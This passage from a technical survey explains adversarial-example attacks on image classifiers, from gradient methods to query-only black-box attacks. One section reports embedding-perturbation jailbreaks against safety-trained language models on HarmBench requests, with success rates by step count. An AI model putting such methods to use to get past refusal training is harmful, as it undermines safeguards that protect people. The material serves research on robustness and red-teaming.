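From this evidence, the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. But if 100,000 restarts don't find one, another gradient method probably won't either.

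Theorems about networks with random weights explain why even the first gradient is such a good guide. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and a single output whose sign gives the class. They scaled the inputs to have length √d, where d is the input dimension. With high probability over the random weights, three things hold:

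- The output is at most of about size 1, whatever the dimension.
- The gradient's length stays above a constant that also does not depend on the dimension.
- Over any distance much shorter than √d, the gradient hardly changes.

The first two facts mean that the output would reach zero after a move of roughly constant length along the gradient, if the gradient stayed the same. The third guarantees that it does stay nearly the same over that distance. A single step therefore changes the sign of the output, and the step is shorter than the input by a factor of about √d. (The third fact needs a different proof for ReLU networks, the most common kind, because their gradients can jump abruptly. The conclusion is the same.)

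To have the same effect as an adversarial perturbation, random noise has to be about √d times longer, where d is the number of input dimensions. That would make the noise roughly as long as the input itself.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. The guaranteed perturbation gets longer with each added layer. They also proved that the result fails when the depth grows as a power of the input dimension, because a random network that deep computes nearly the same output for every input and so has no adversarial inputs.

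These theorems describe how things scale, and their constants are loose. For smooth networks and a 90% chance of success, Bubeck and colleagues prove an upper limit on the step length, but that limit is at least 97. A photograph with 150,528 numbers has an input length of 388, so the proof alone does not guarantee that the change is invisible.

More importantly, these networks are untrained, so their answers are arbitrary and their weights are independent of the images. Training makes the weights depend on the data and usually makes the outputs larger on familiar images, which could move the boundary farther away or bend it. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around an input. Near-linearity explains why gradients find nearby errors so quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that there are errors nearby, because a linear function with a gentle enough slope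 is robust.

### Where one step fails

Experiments on trained networks give mixed results. The table shows the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured for a wide CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Clean images | One-step attack (FGSM) | Multi-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
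| FGSM perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

After ordinary training, one step broke about two thirds of the images that the network had got right, and PGD broke 96% of them. The loss around those images is linear enough for one step to work most of the time. On the remaining images, the gradient must change along the way. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount using only the gradient at the start, so if the gradient's sign reverses for some pixels along the way, changing them further lowers the loss. Mądry's team found successful perturbations that pointed slightly against the original gradient, and the perturbations resembled that gradient less as the budget grew.

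In the second row, the network scored higher under FGSM than on clean photographs, but it had no protection at all against PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen the same effect when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, and called it label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the signs of the gradient contain information about the label that the network can learn to use. Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that a network can fit them without becoming robust to any others. This was less of a problem with smaller perturbation budgets, because one step then ended close to where PGD would have.

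One-step training doesn't always fail like this. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work in which FGSM from a random starting point, with suitable training settings, matched PGD as a training method. FGSM needs only a fraction of the computation. But a one-step test isn't enough to tell whether the training has worked.

Adding steps to an attack brings diminishing returns when the network has a sound defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a defended CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 60.44% against one step, 52.70% against twenty and 51.07% against a hundred. The first nineteen additional steps caused the network to misclassify another 7.7% of the test images, and the next eighty only 1.6%. Mądry and colleagues found a similar pattern on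 their defended MNIST network. Its accuracy was 95.6% against one step, 93.2% against forty, and 89.3% against a hundred steps repeated from twenty starting points, which takes 2,000 gradients per image.

### Gradient steps on language-model embeddings

A language model converts each token of its input, usually a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so FGSM and PGD work on them as they do on pixels. Ciosek and colleagues tested such attacks on three open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They took requests from the HarmBench benchmark and left out those that a model already answered without an attack. Each attack perturbed the request's embeddings within a fixed L-infinity budget, and a second model judged whether the reply was harmful.

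| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate by 48 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B, 31 on Llama-2-7B and 23 on Qwen3-4B. The relative increases were much more alike, with the rate rising by a factor of between 2.6 and 3 on all three models. The budget was the same for one step as for ten, so the improvement came from recomputing the gradient. Most of these percentages have a margin of error of about five points. Success also rose on every model in a second benchmark with only 50 requests per model, including from 22% to 60% on Qwen2.5-3B.

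These rates are far below the near-total success of PGD on undefended image classifiers, probably partly because the attack raises the score of a chosen target output, which is only a proxy for what the judge assesses in the full reply. The team also chose the budget to suit their own faster attack, and a larger budget might have suited PGD better. The experiment compares gradient steps with one another, not with random noise of the same size.

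Ten steps also take ten times as long. On Qwen2.5-3B, the one-step attack handled 6.3 requests per second and ten-step PGD handled 0.6, which gave about 1.5 and 0.45 successes per second. One step is therefore better for finding as many failures as possible across thousands of inputs, while more steps are better for finding a failure on one particular input.

The faster attack replaces the gradient with a rough prediction, computed from the model's internal state by a linear formula. In one test with an L2 budget, the predicted gradient had the right sign for only 61% of the numbers, and its cosine with the true gradient was 0.39, which is still much better than random sampling would typically find. The attack succeeded on 12.6% of requests with the predicted gradient and 6.1% with the exact one. If the target score were linear and were also what the judge measured, the exact gradient would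 do at least as well as the predicted one, so at least one of those assumptions is false here.

Repeating the step helped much less when the gradients were predicted. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten predicted steps raised success from 11.6% to 18.7%, but on Qwen3-4B they lowered it slightly. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors accumulate from step to step.

Perturbing embeddings doesn't give an attacker a usable prompt, because the perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to actual tokens. Searches over real tokens use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then test each one.

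### Masked gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when there are misclassified inputs close to the image. Suppose the first layer of a network rounds every pixel to black or white. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction to search in. But a change of only 0.02 can still switch a pixel at 0.49 from black to white. Researchers call this gradient masking, where a network looks robust because the attack's search is weak.

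Masking can arise unintentionally. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L-infinity attacks learned first-layer filters that threshold the pixels. When they attacked it under an L2 budget, PGD found few errors even at a length of 4.5. They first took this as a sign of significant resistance to L2 attacks, but withdrew that reading in a later version of the paper. Changes of that length are large enough to turn one digit into another, so no classifier should keep its original answer. The network also proved far more fragile under an attack that needs no gradients.

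Attacking with a very large perturbation limit is a simple test for gradient masking. One early defence reportedly kept 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. The reported accuracy therefore reflected only FGSM's failure to find effective perturbations.

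Even without masking, a success rate is only a lower bound on how many images an attacker could break. In one test by Shirian and colleagues, an attack on an ImageNet vision transformer succeeded on 63.5% of images. When the team added the limit on individual pixel values, success rose to 67.25%. An extra limit can only rule out perturbations, so the original attack must have missed some that would have worked.

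To guard against weak searches, most researchers now report results from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three of them follow gradients, including two versions of PGD with different losses, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking does not affect it in the same way (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025).

AutoAttack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A technique called MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, the modified network scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the highest figure Bunzel lists. It scores 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, which computes gradients using a smoother function in place of the added operation. The unmodified network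 scores 73.71%. At least on CIFAR-10, then, the apparent gain seems to have come entirely from masking, and RobustBench ranks the unmodified network first.

### Adversarial training and the best current results

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested searches. For network weights θ, the aim is

minimize over θ the average of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

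The inner search uses PGD to look for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most. The outer search adjusts the weights, as in ordinary training, to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the maximum loss within the perturbation budget were close to zero for some image, no perturbation within that budget could fool the network on that image. PGD only approximates this maximum, so a low loss on the perturbations it finds does not guarantee that no others would fool the network.

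Training with seven PGD steps per weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. It also needs larger networks. Small networks that could learn MNIST with standard training sometimes failed under PGD training and gave the same answer for every image. Mądry and colleagues suggest that a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

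Their defended CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate against twenty-step PGD in 2017. The leading network on RobustBench, from 2024, is 73.71% accurate against the harder AutoAttack and 93.68% accurate on clean images. It was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, it contained no model newer than 2024.

On ImageNet, with half the budget, the best listed model has an accuracy of 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true accuracy under attack may be a little lower. The record before MeanSparse was 59.56%. Progress has been slowest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The most robust model listed for it also uses MeanSparse and scores 44.78% under AutoAttack.

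Bunzel found that the defended networks were less accurate on clean images than undefended ones of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

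## Estimating a direction from queries: how answers add up

PGD and the other gradient attacks need the network's weights. A score-based attack can only submit images and read the scores, so it has to work out a useful direction from those scores. The best score-based attacks change the label of nearly every photograph on undefended networks, usually within a few hundred queries, even though each query returns only a few useful numbers and a photograph has 150,528 or more numbers to change.

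### One pixel value at a time

The most direct method changes one pixel value slightly and measures the effect on the score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea, and Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe it as one of the first score-based attacks to come into wide use. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which means optimization that uses a function's values but not its gradients. For pixel value number i, the attack queries the network twice and computes

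ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in that value alone, and h is 0.0001. The function f is the logarithm of the true class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest other probability. The logarithms help because a trained network often gives one class almost all of the probability.

Inception v3, an ImageNet network, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Estimating one full gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, two per number, and an attack would need that many at every step. ZOO instead updates 128 randomly chosen values at a time. For large images, it also searches over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges the pattern to fit the photograph, which leaves 3,072 numbers to choose. With 1,500 rounds per image, or about 384,000 queries, it changed the labels of 88.9% of the photographs. Carlini and Wagner's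 attack, which ZOO is based on but which uses true gradients, succeeded on all of them with perturbations about a third as long.

One image ZOO failed on was a photograph of a bagel, which the network recognized with 97% confidence. Chen and colleagues then tried the harder task of making the network call it a grand piano, a class with an initial probability of 0.0006%. ZOO succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, by starting with a coarse pattern and refining it twice. Without that coarse-to-fine schedule, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

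### Random directions

An attack can also change every pixel value at once, in a random direction, and measure how much the score moves. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws n random Gaussian directions uᵢ, queries the network on both sides of the image along each one, and adds up the directions, weighted by the results:

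ĝ = (1/2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

F is the probability of the class that the attacker wants, and σ is a small step, 0.001 in the experiments. A direction that raises F a lot gets a large positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with the estimate in place of the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(ĝ)).

Each estimate used 50 queries, in 25 pairs. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack made Inception v3 give the target class in 99.2% of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median is about a fiftieth of the number ZOO's formula needs for one full gradient, and is enough for 231 steps. Because 25 random directions can capture very little of a gradient with 268,203 components, each step must have followed a very poor estimate.

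### Keeping a change only if the score improves

Other attacks don't estimate the gradient. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions. It adds a step of length 0.2 along that direction and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. If not, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel.

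SimBA changed ResNet-50's labels for 98.6% of ImageNet photographs, using an average of 1,665 queries. The average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 3.98, which corresponds to about 400 accepted steps. A version that adds smooth, low-frequency waves instead of changing single pixel values needed an average of 1,283 queries but failed slightly more often. SimBA was also tested on Google's commercial image-recognition service with 50 photographs, and it removed the top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 queries each. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes it as a strong baseline.

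*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) follows the same rule but makes larger changes. Under an L-infinity budget ε, it works as follows.

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour in each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each colour.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the true class's lead over the best other class. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
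4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 73 | 11 |
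| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images, before any search. The stripes were sampled at random, but Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this type of noise because they had found convolutional networks especially sensitive to it. To test how much the search depends on such knowledge, they attacked ResNet-50 with plain random noise in place of the stripes and scattered pixels of random sign in place of the squares. The attack still succeeded on every image, but needed 393 queries on average instead of 73.

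SimBA does worse than Square Attack when the perturbation has to stay short. With Euclidean length limited to 5, the low-frequency version of SimBA failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50, while Square Attack failed on 0.7%. SimBA uses each direction only once, so it can never undo a step that turns out to be a poor use of the allowed length.

### A million directions on a linear function

These attacks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from the experiments why they need so few queries. We can isolate one cause by studying a linear function. The figures below are calculated from this idealized model, not measured.

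Suppose the score is w·x + b, where x has d = 150,528 numbers. The searcher draws N = 1,000,000 random directions of length 1 and tests a small step along each. One way to use the results is to keep the direction that raised the score most. By the exponential bound on the cosines of random directions, at most about N × exp(−dt²/2) of them should have a cosine of at least t with the gradient. This number falls to one at

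t = √(2 ln N / d) = √(27.6 / 150,528) ≈ 0.0135.

The bound slightly overstates the probability, and a closer calculation gives an average cosine of 0.0125 for the best direction. Both methods put the cosine at about 0.013, so the best of a million directions is still almost perpendicular to the gradient.

The searcher could instead keep only one bit from each test, whether the score rose or fell, then reverse every direction that lowered the score and add up all one million directions. Each direction has a small part along the gradient and a much larger part perpendicular to it, and the two parts add up differently.

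- **Along the gradient.** The cosine of a random direction is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its average absolute size is √(2/(πd)), or 0.0021. After the reversals, all of these parts point the same way, and their total length is N√(2/(πd)), or about 2,057.
- **Perpendicular to the gradient.** These parts have length close to 1 and point in unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel. The sum of N of them has a length of about √N, or 1,000.

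The ratio of the two lengths is a = √(2N/(πd)), or 2.06, and the cosine of the sum with the gradient is

a / √(1 + a²) ≈ 0.90.

To cross a flat decision boundary at distance r, a step in a typical random direction must have length 388r. The required length is nearly 80r for the best of a million random directions and 1.1r for their signed sum. For the best of N independent directions to reach a cosine of 0.90 with the boundary's normal, N would need more than 54,000 digits.

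| Directions tested | Cosine of the best one | Cosine of the signed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.90 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.999 |

The signed sum is more accurate than picking the single best direction, even though it uses only the signs of the scores and picking the best requires the scores themselves. Adding the scores to the sum helps surprisingly little. If the searcher weights each direction by the size of the change, as NES does, the ratio becomes √(N/d) and the cosine rises from 0.90 to 0.93. With one-bit answers, the searcher therefore needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many queries for the same accuracy.

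### Combining answers and adapting to them

None of the million directions in this calculation depends on an earlier answer, so the searcher could send all the queries at once and add up the results afterwards to get the final perturbation. Much of the gain over best-of-N therefore comes from combining all the answers instead of keeping only one, and doesn't require queries that build on earlier answers.

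SimBA tests each direction from the last image it kept. On a linear function, a step changes the score by the same amount wherever it starts, so SimBA would accept exactly the same steps if it tested them all on the original image. The only benefit of building on earlier steps would then be the chance to stop early.

Adaptivity matters when the useful direction changes along the path. Queries very close to the original image can reveal at most the input gradient there, however many a searcher sends, and the best attack from that information is a single gradient step. On a network trained against one-step attacks, such a step can fail where PGD succeeds. An attack without access to gradients would face the same problem, so it would have to move part of the way, send new queries from there and correct its direction.

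In the linear model, one NES estimate from 25 directions in 268,203 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the gradient. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the 231 estimates in a typical run would together reach a cosine of about 0.15. The NES attack takes a step after each estimate, without waiting for an accurate one, so it combines answers across steps and still follows slow changes in the gradient.

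### How many queries a gradient is worth

Mathematicians studied this kind of search long before anyone used it on image classifiers. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, a study later published with Vladimir Spokoiny, analysed a method that takes one random direction u at a time:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − h × [(f(xₖ + μu) − f(xₖ)) / μ] × u,

where μ is a small test distance and h sets the step size. On smooth convex functions, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, this needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent.

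The factor d comes from the part of each estimate that is perpendicular to the gradient. The bracketed slope times u equals the gradient on average, but any single estimate is mostly perpendicular to it, and its squared length is about d times that of the gradient. The method has to take steps about d times smaller to keep the perpendicular parts from outweighing the progress. Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient directly with comparatively little computation. Nesterov notes that it takes at most about four times as much computation as the function itself, however many inputs the function has.

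Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that the factor d is unavoidable in the worst case. They considered convex functions with random noise, where the searcher can evaluate two points under the same noise. After k steps, the error is proportional to 1/√k for a gradient method and √(d/k) for their two-point method. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² gradient steps or d/ε² pairs of evaluations, and no method that uses such pairs can do better by more than a constant factor. Their lower bound relies on the noise, since d + 1 exact values of a linear function are enough to determine its gradient.

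The same paper includes a bound for methods that combine m random directions in each step, with an error after k steps proportional to √(1 + d/m)/√k. If the total number of directions, Q = m × k, is fixed, this equals √((m + d)/Q), so increasing m from 1 to d raises the bound by a factor of only about √2. For this class of functions, a searcher can therefore send up to d queries at once between steps while needing at most about twice as many queries in total. Batches larger than d mostly waste queries on refining a gradient estimate that is already good.

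Square Attack averages 197 queries on Inception v3, though an attack should require millions if gradient attacks take ten steps and each step is equivalent to d queries. One reason for the gap is that the theorems concern getting close to a function's minimum, while an attack only has to cross a boundary. According to Guo and colleagues, an attack doesn't have to choose its direction carefully when the boundary is near.

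A rough calculation suggests that even a very inaccurate estimate of the direction can work. A perturbation that changes all 268,203 numbers by 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 25.9. In the ZOO experiments, Carlini and Wagner's attack crossed Inception v3's boundary at an average length of 0.37, about 70 times shorter. If the boundary were flat, any direction with a cosine of about 0.014 would be enough. A random direction reaches that cosine about once in twenty trillion draws, whereas the signed sum in the linear model reaches it after fewer than a hundred.

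Square Attack's query counts are of the same order, but the comparison is rough because squares are not random directions and the distance to the boundary varies between images. The calculation also explains why such poor estimates of the gradient work so well. When the perturbation budget is large, the attack succeeds at a cosine that is very small but still far larger than independent draws would reach.

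### When the answers don't add up

The reasoning so far depends on small changes to the input having small, consistent effects on the score. In one test by Guo and colleagues on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting a random low-frequency wave lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the waves. The figure was 73% for changes to single pixel values. Both figures would be 100% for a linear function, excluding directions that have no effect, so real networks come fairly close, especially for smooth changes.

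In a flat region, the score stays the same in every direction, so adding up the answers to many queries gives zero. The thresholding filters in Mądry and colleagues' digit network make the score nearly flat for small changes. At a Euclidean length of 2.5, the network kept 75.8% accuracy against SimBA and 36.0% against PGD with a hundred restarts. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%, probably because changing a whole square at once pushes pixels past the thresholds. Larger steps can therefore change the score even where small steps don't.

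Some services return scores for only the few highest-scoring classes, so an attacker who wants an image of skiers labelled "dog" gets no score for "dog" to improve. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog and gradually changing it into the picture of the skiers while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. On ImageNet, when the network returned only the top class and its score, this succeeded on 93.6% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624.

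On a rugged function, small steps change the score, but the change is a poor guide to the effect of a longer step. In the linear model, suppose that a share q of the signs are wrong at random. The part of the sum along the gradient is then multiplied by 1 − 2q, while the perpendicular part stays the same length. If 45% of the signs are wrong, the cosine after a million queries falls from 0.90 to 0.20, and restoring it takes a hundred times as many queries. At 50%, more queries don't help. Keeping only changes that improve the score isn't a reliable remedy, because the search can get stuck where every nearby change makes the score worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a simplified form of their search converges on smooth functions to a point where the gradient is close to zero, but the label there may still be correct.

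The extreme case is a single isolated target. If the only replies in the game of guessing a number from one to a million are "correct" and "wrong", each wrong guess rules out only that number. Every reply before the last is the same, so the player could do just as well by choosing the whole list of guesses in advance. Any list without repeats takes about 500,000 guesses on average, so the best possible search is only twice as fast as random sampling with repeats.

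An attacker who receives only labels has almost no differences to add up near the original image, because nearly every small change there returns the same label. The signed sum becomes usable only at the decision boundary, where small steps fall on both sides. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) applies it there.

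## Attacks that see only the model's final decision

An attack that uses only labels usually reaches the decision boundary by starting with an image that the network already gets wrong and moving it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind that worked on ImageNet photographs.

### The Boundary Attack

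In its untargeted form, the attack works as follows.

1. Choose every pixel value at random. If the network happens to give this image the photograph's correct label, draw again.
2. Take a small sideways step in a random direction, which changes the image but keeps it at the same distance from the photograph.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the photograph.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
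5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, adjusting both step sizes along the way, until the steps towards the photograph have shrunk to almost nothing.

The sideways steps are necessary because an image right at the decision boundary can't move straight towards the photograph without being classified correctly again. Some random sideways steps carry the image slightly further into the misclassified region, which leaves room for a small step towards the photograph.

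The attack sets its step sizes by how often the steps succeed. If the boundary is flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary probably bends within that distance, and the attack shortens the step. If half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack adjusts the length of its steps towards the photograph in a similar way.

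Random sampling is enough to find the starting image because that image can be at any distance from the photograph and can receive any of the 999 labels other than the correct one. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image of random pixels lies more than 110 units from any photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, while the attack's final images on ResNet-50 were typically about 0.12 units away. Independent random draws would practically never produce a wrongly labelled image that close.

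Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs. They reported the median squared change per pixel value, which the table also shows as a Euclidean length. A forward pass computes the network's answer, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Median squared change | Euclidean length | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 | – |
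| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 1,200,000 forward |
| DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 | 7 forward, 37 backward |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack did with gradients, although the latter was run at its default settings and might have done better with tuning. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image, or about eight for each pixel value, and most of them went into shrinking a perturbation that was already invisible. In one targeted example, the search started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

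A search along a single random direction needs far larger changes to the image than the Boundary Attack. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to photographs until ResNet-50 changed its answer. The noise required had a median length of 46.7, about 380 times the Boundary Attack's 0.12 and close to the factor of 388 expected for a flat boundary. The close agreement is partly luck, since the two teams used different photographs.

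Masking a network's gradients doesn't protect it from the Boundary Attack, because the attack doesn't use gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its gradients nearly vanish. FGSM failed completely on these networks. Distillation raised the median length of the Boundary Attack's perturbations only from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

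The attack was less effective on two commercial image-recognition models, one for brands and one for celebrities. A few final images were as close to the originals as those on ImageNet, but most had a typical change of 3% to 10% of the brightness range, which was sometimes slightly noticeable.

### HopSkipJump

A rejected step in the Boundary Attack gives almost no information about which direction to try next. HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, uses information from rejections as well as acceptances. It repeats a cycle of three operations.

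1. **Boundary search.** Take the line from the current wrong-label image to the photograph, and repeatedly halve the section that contains the boundary. Stop very close to the boundary, on the wrong-label side.
2. **Direction estimate.** From that point x, test B random directions uᵢ of length 1 with a small step δ, and add them up with the signs of the answers.
3. **Step.** Move along the estimated direction, further into the wrong-label region. Start with a step of D/√t, where D is the distance to the photograph and t is the number of the cycle, and halve it until the label is wrong.

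The formula for the direction estimate is

v = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. This is the signed sum from the linear model, computed at the boundary, where the answers vary.

The step in the third operation moves the image further from the photograph, but it also changes the direction of the line between them. If the estimate is good, the new line is closer to the boundary's normal, so the next boundary search finds a crossing point nearer to the photograph.

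The test step δ can be too long or too short. If the boundary curves, a long step distorts the estimate. Let S be the highest score of any wrong class minus the correct class's score, so that a label reveals only the sign of S. Chen and colleagues prove that the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient of S satisfies

cos(angle) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how fast the gradient can change. On a flat boundary, L is zero and the average estimate is exactly right. Otherwise, the possible error grows with the square of δ × d, so δ should shrink in proportion to 1/d. The attack uses δ = D/d.

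If δ is too short, all the tests can land on the same side of the boundary. A random step of length δ moves only about δ/√d along the normal, so the boundary search has to get within about that distance of the boundary. This takes about 26 halvings on an ImageNet photograph. Because the search never lands exactly on the boundary, one answer is usually a little more common than the other. The attack subtracts the average answer from each φ to reduce the error this causes.

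The bound applies to the average of many estimates, and any single estimate is much worse. The attack starts with B = 100 and increases it in proportion to √t. In the linear model, a sum of 100 answers has a cosine of only 0.02 with the normal of an ImageNet classifier's boundary. Like NES, the attack depends on following many poor estimates one after another.

The table shows median Euclidean distances for 100 ImageNet photographs on a 50-layer ResNet. The last column is a calculation for comparison that assumes a flat boundary at a distance of 0.12 and an attacker who puts every query into one signed sum.

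| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, targeted | Flat-boundary calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.75 | 72.0 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.30 | 38.8 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump was within about a factor of two of the idealized calculation. The gap was larger at the start, probably because the attack uses some queries to search for the boundary and has to change direction as the boundary curves. A version for L-infinity budgets reached a median perturbation of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, just above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and 0.007 after 20,000.

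Targeted attacks needed many more queries. They started from a photograph of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of these starting points led the search to a poor local minimum. They prove that an attack using the true gradient converges to a point where the perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal. Such a point can be a local minimum and may not be the nearest error.

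HopSkipJump also did slightly better than a gradient attack on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, whose thresholding filters make gradients hard to follow. With 50,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

### Smoother directions and ray search

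Many of these techniques are older than the work on neural networks. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer point out in *SurFree* that people trying to remove digital watermarks from images faced the same problem, because the detector's output showed only whether the mark was present. Publications on watermark removal from 1997 onwards already included boundary searches, gradient estimates at the boundary and searches in fewer dimensions. According to *SurFree*, attacking an ImageNet classifier takes around a million queries with the Boundary Attack, tens of thousands with HopSkipJump and a few thousand with one of its successors.

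An attack can save queries by drawing its test directions from a smaller subspace. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump, does this with smooth patterns, among others. Smooth patterns help because they contain more of a real network's gradient than a random subspace of the same size would. In the linear model, a random subspace doesn't help. If it has m dimensions, a sum of B answers points more accurately along the part of the gradient inside the subspace, by a factor of √(d/m), but that part is only √(m/d) of the gradient's length. The two factors cancel as long as B is much smaller than m. A drawback of using any smaller subspace is that the nearest error within it may be further away than the nearest error overall.

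SurFree skips the direction estimate. It picks a random direction at right angles to the line between the photograph and the current image, and searches the plane containing that line and direction. If the boundary is flat, the closest wrong-label point in that plane lies on the circle whose diameter joins the photograph and the current image. The attack therefore searches over only one angle. Each successful search shortens the perturbation immediately, whereas HopSkipJump makes no progress while it queries the model to estimate a direction.

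Ray search looks for the perturbation direction θ that minimizes f(θ), the distance from the photograph to the nearest wrong-label point in that direction. Measuring f(θ) exactly takes a whole boundary search, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query. The attacker tests a point at the current distance along the new direction, and if the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer that way. An attack called Sign-OPT combines the results of such tests in a signed sum.

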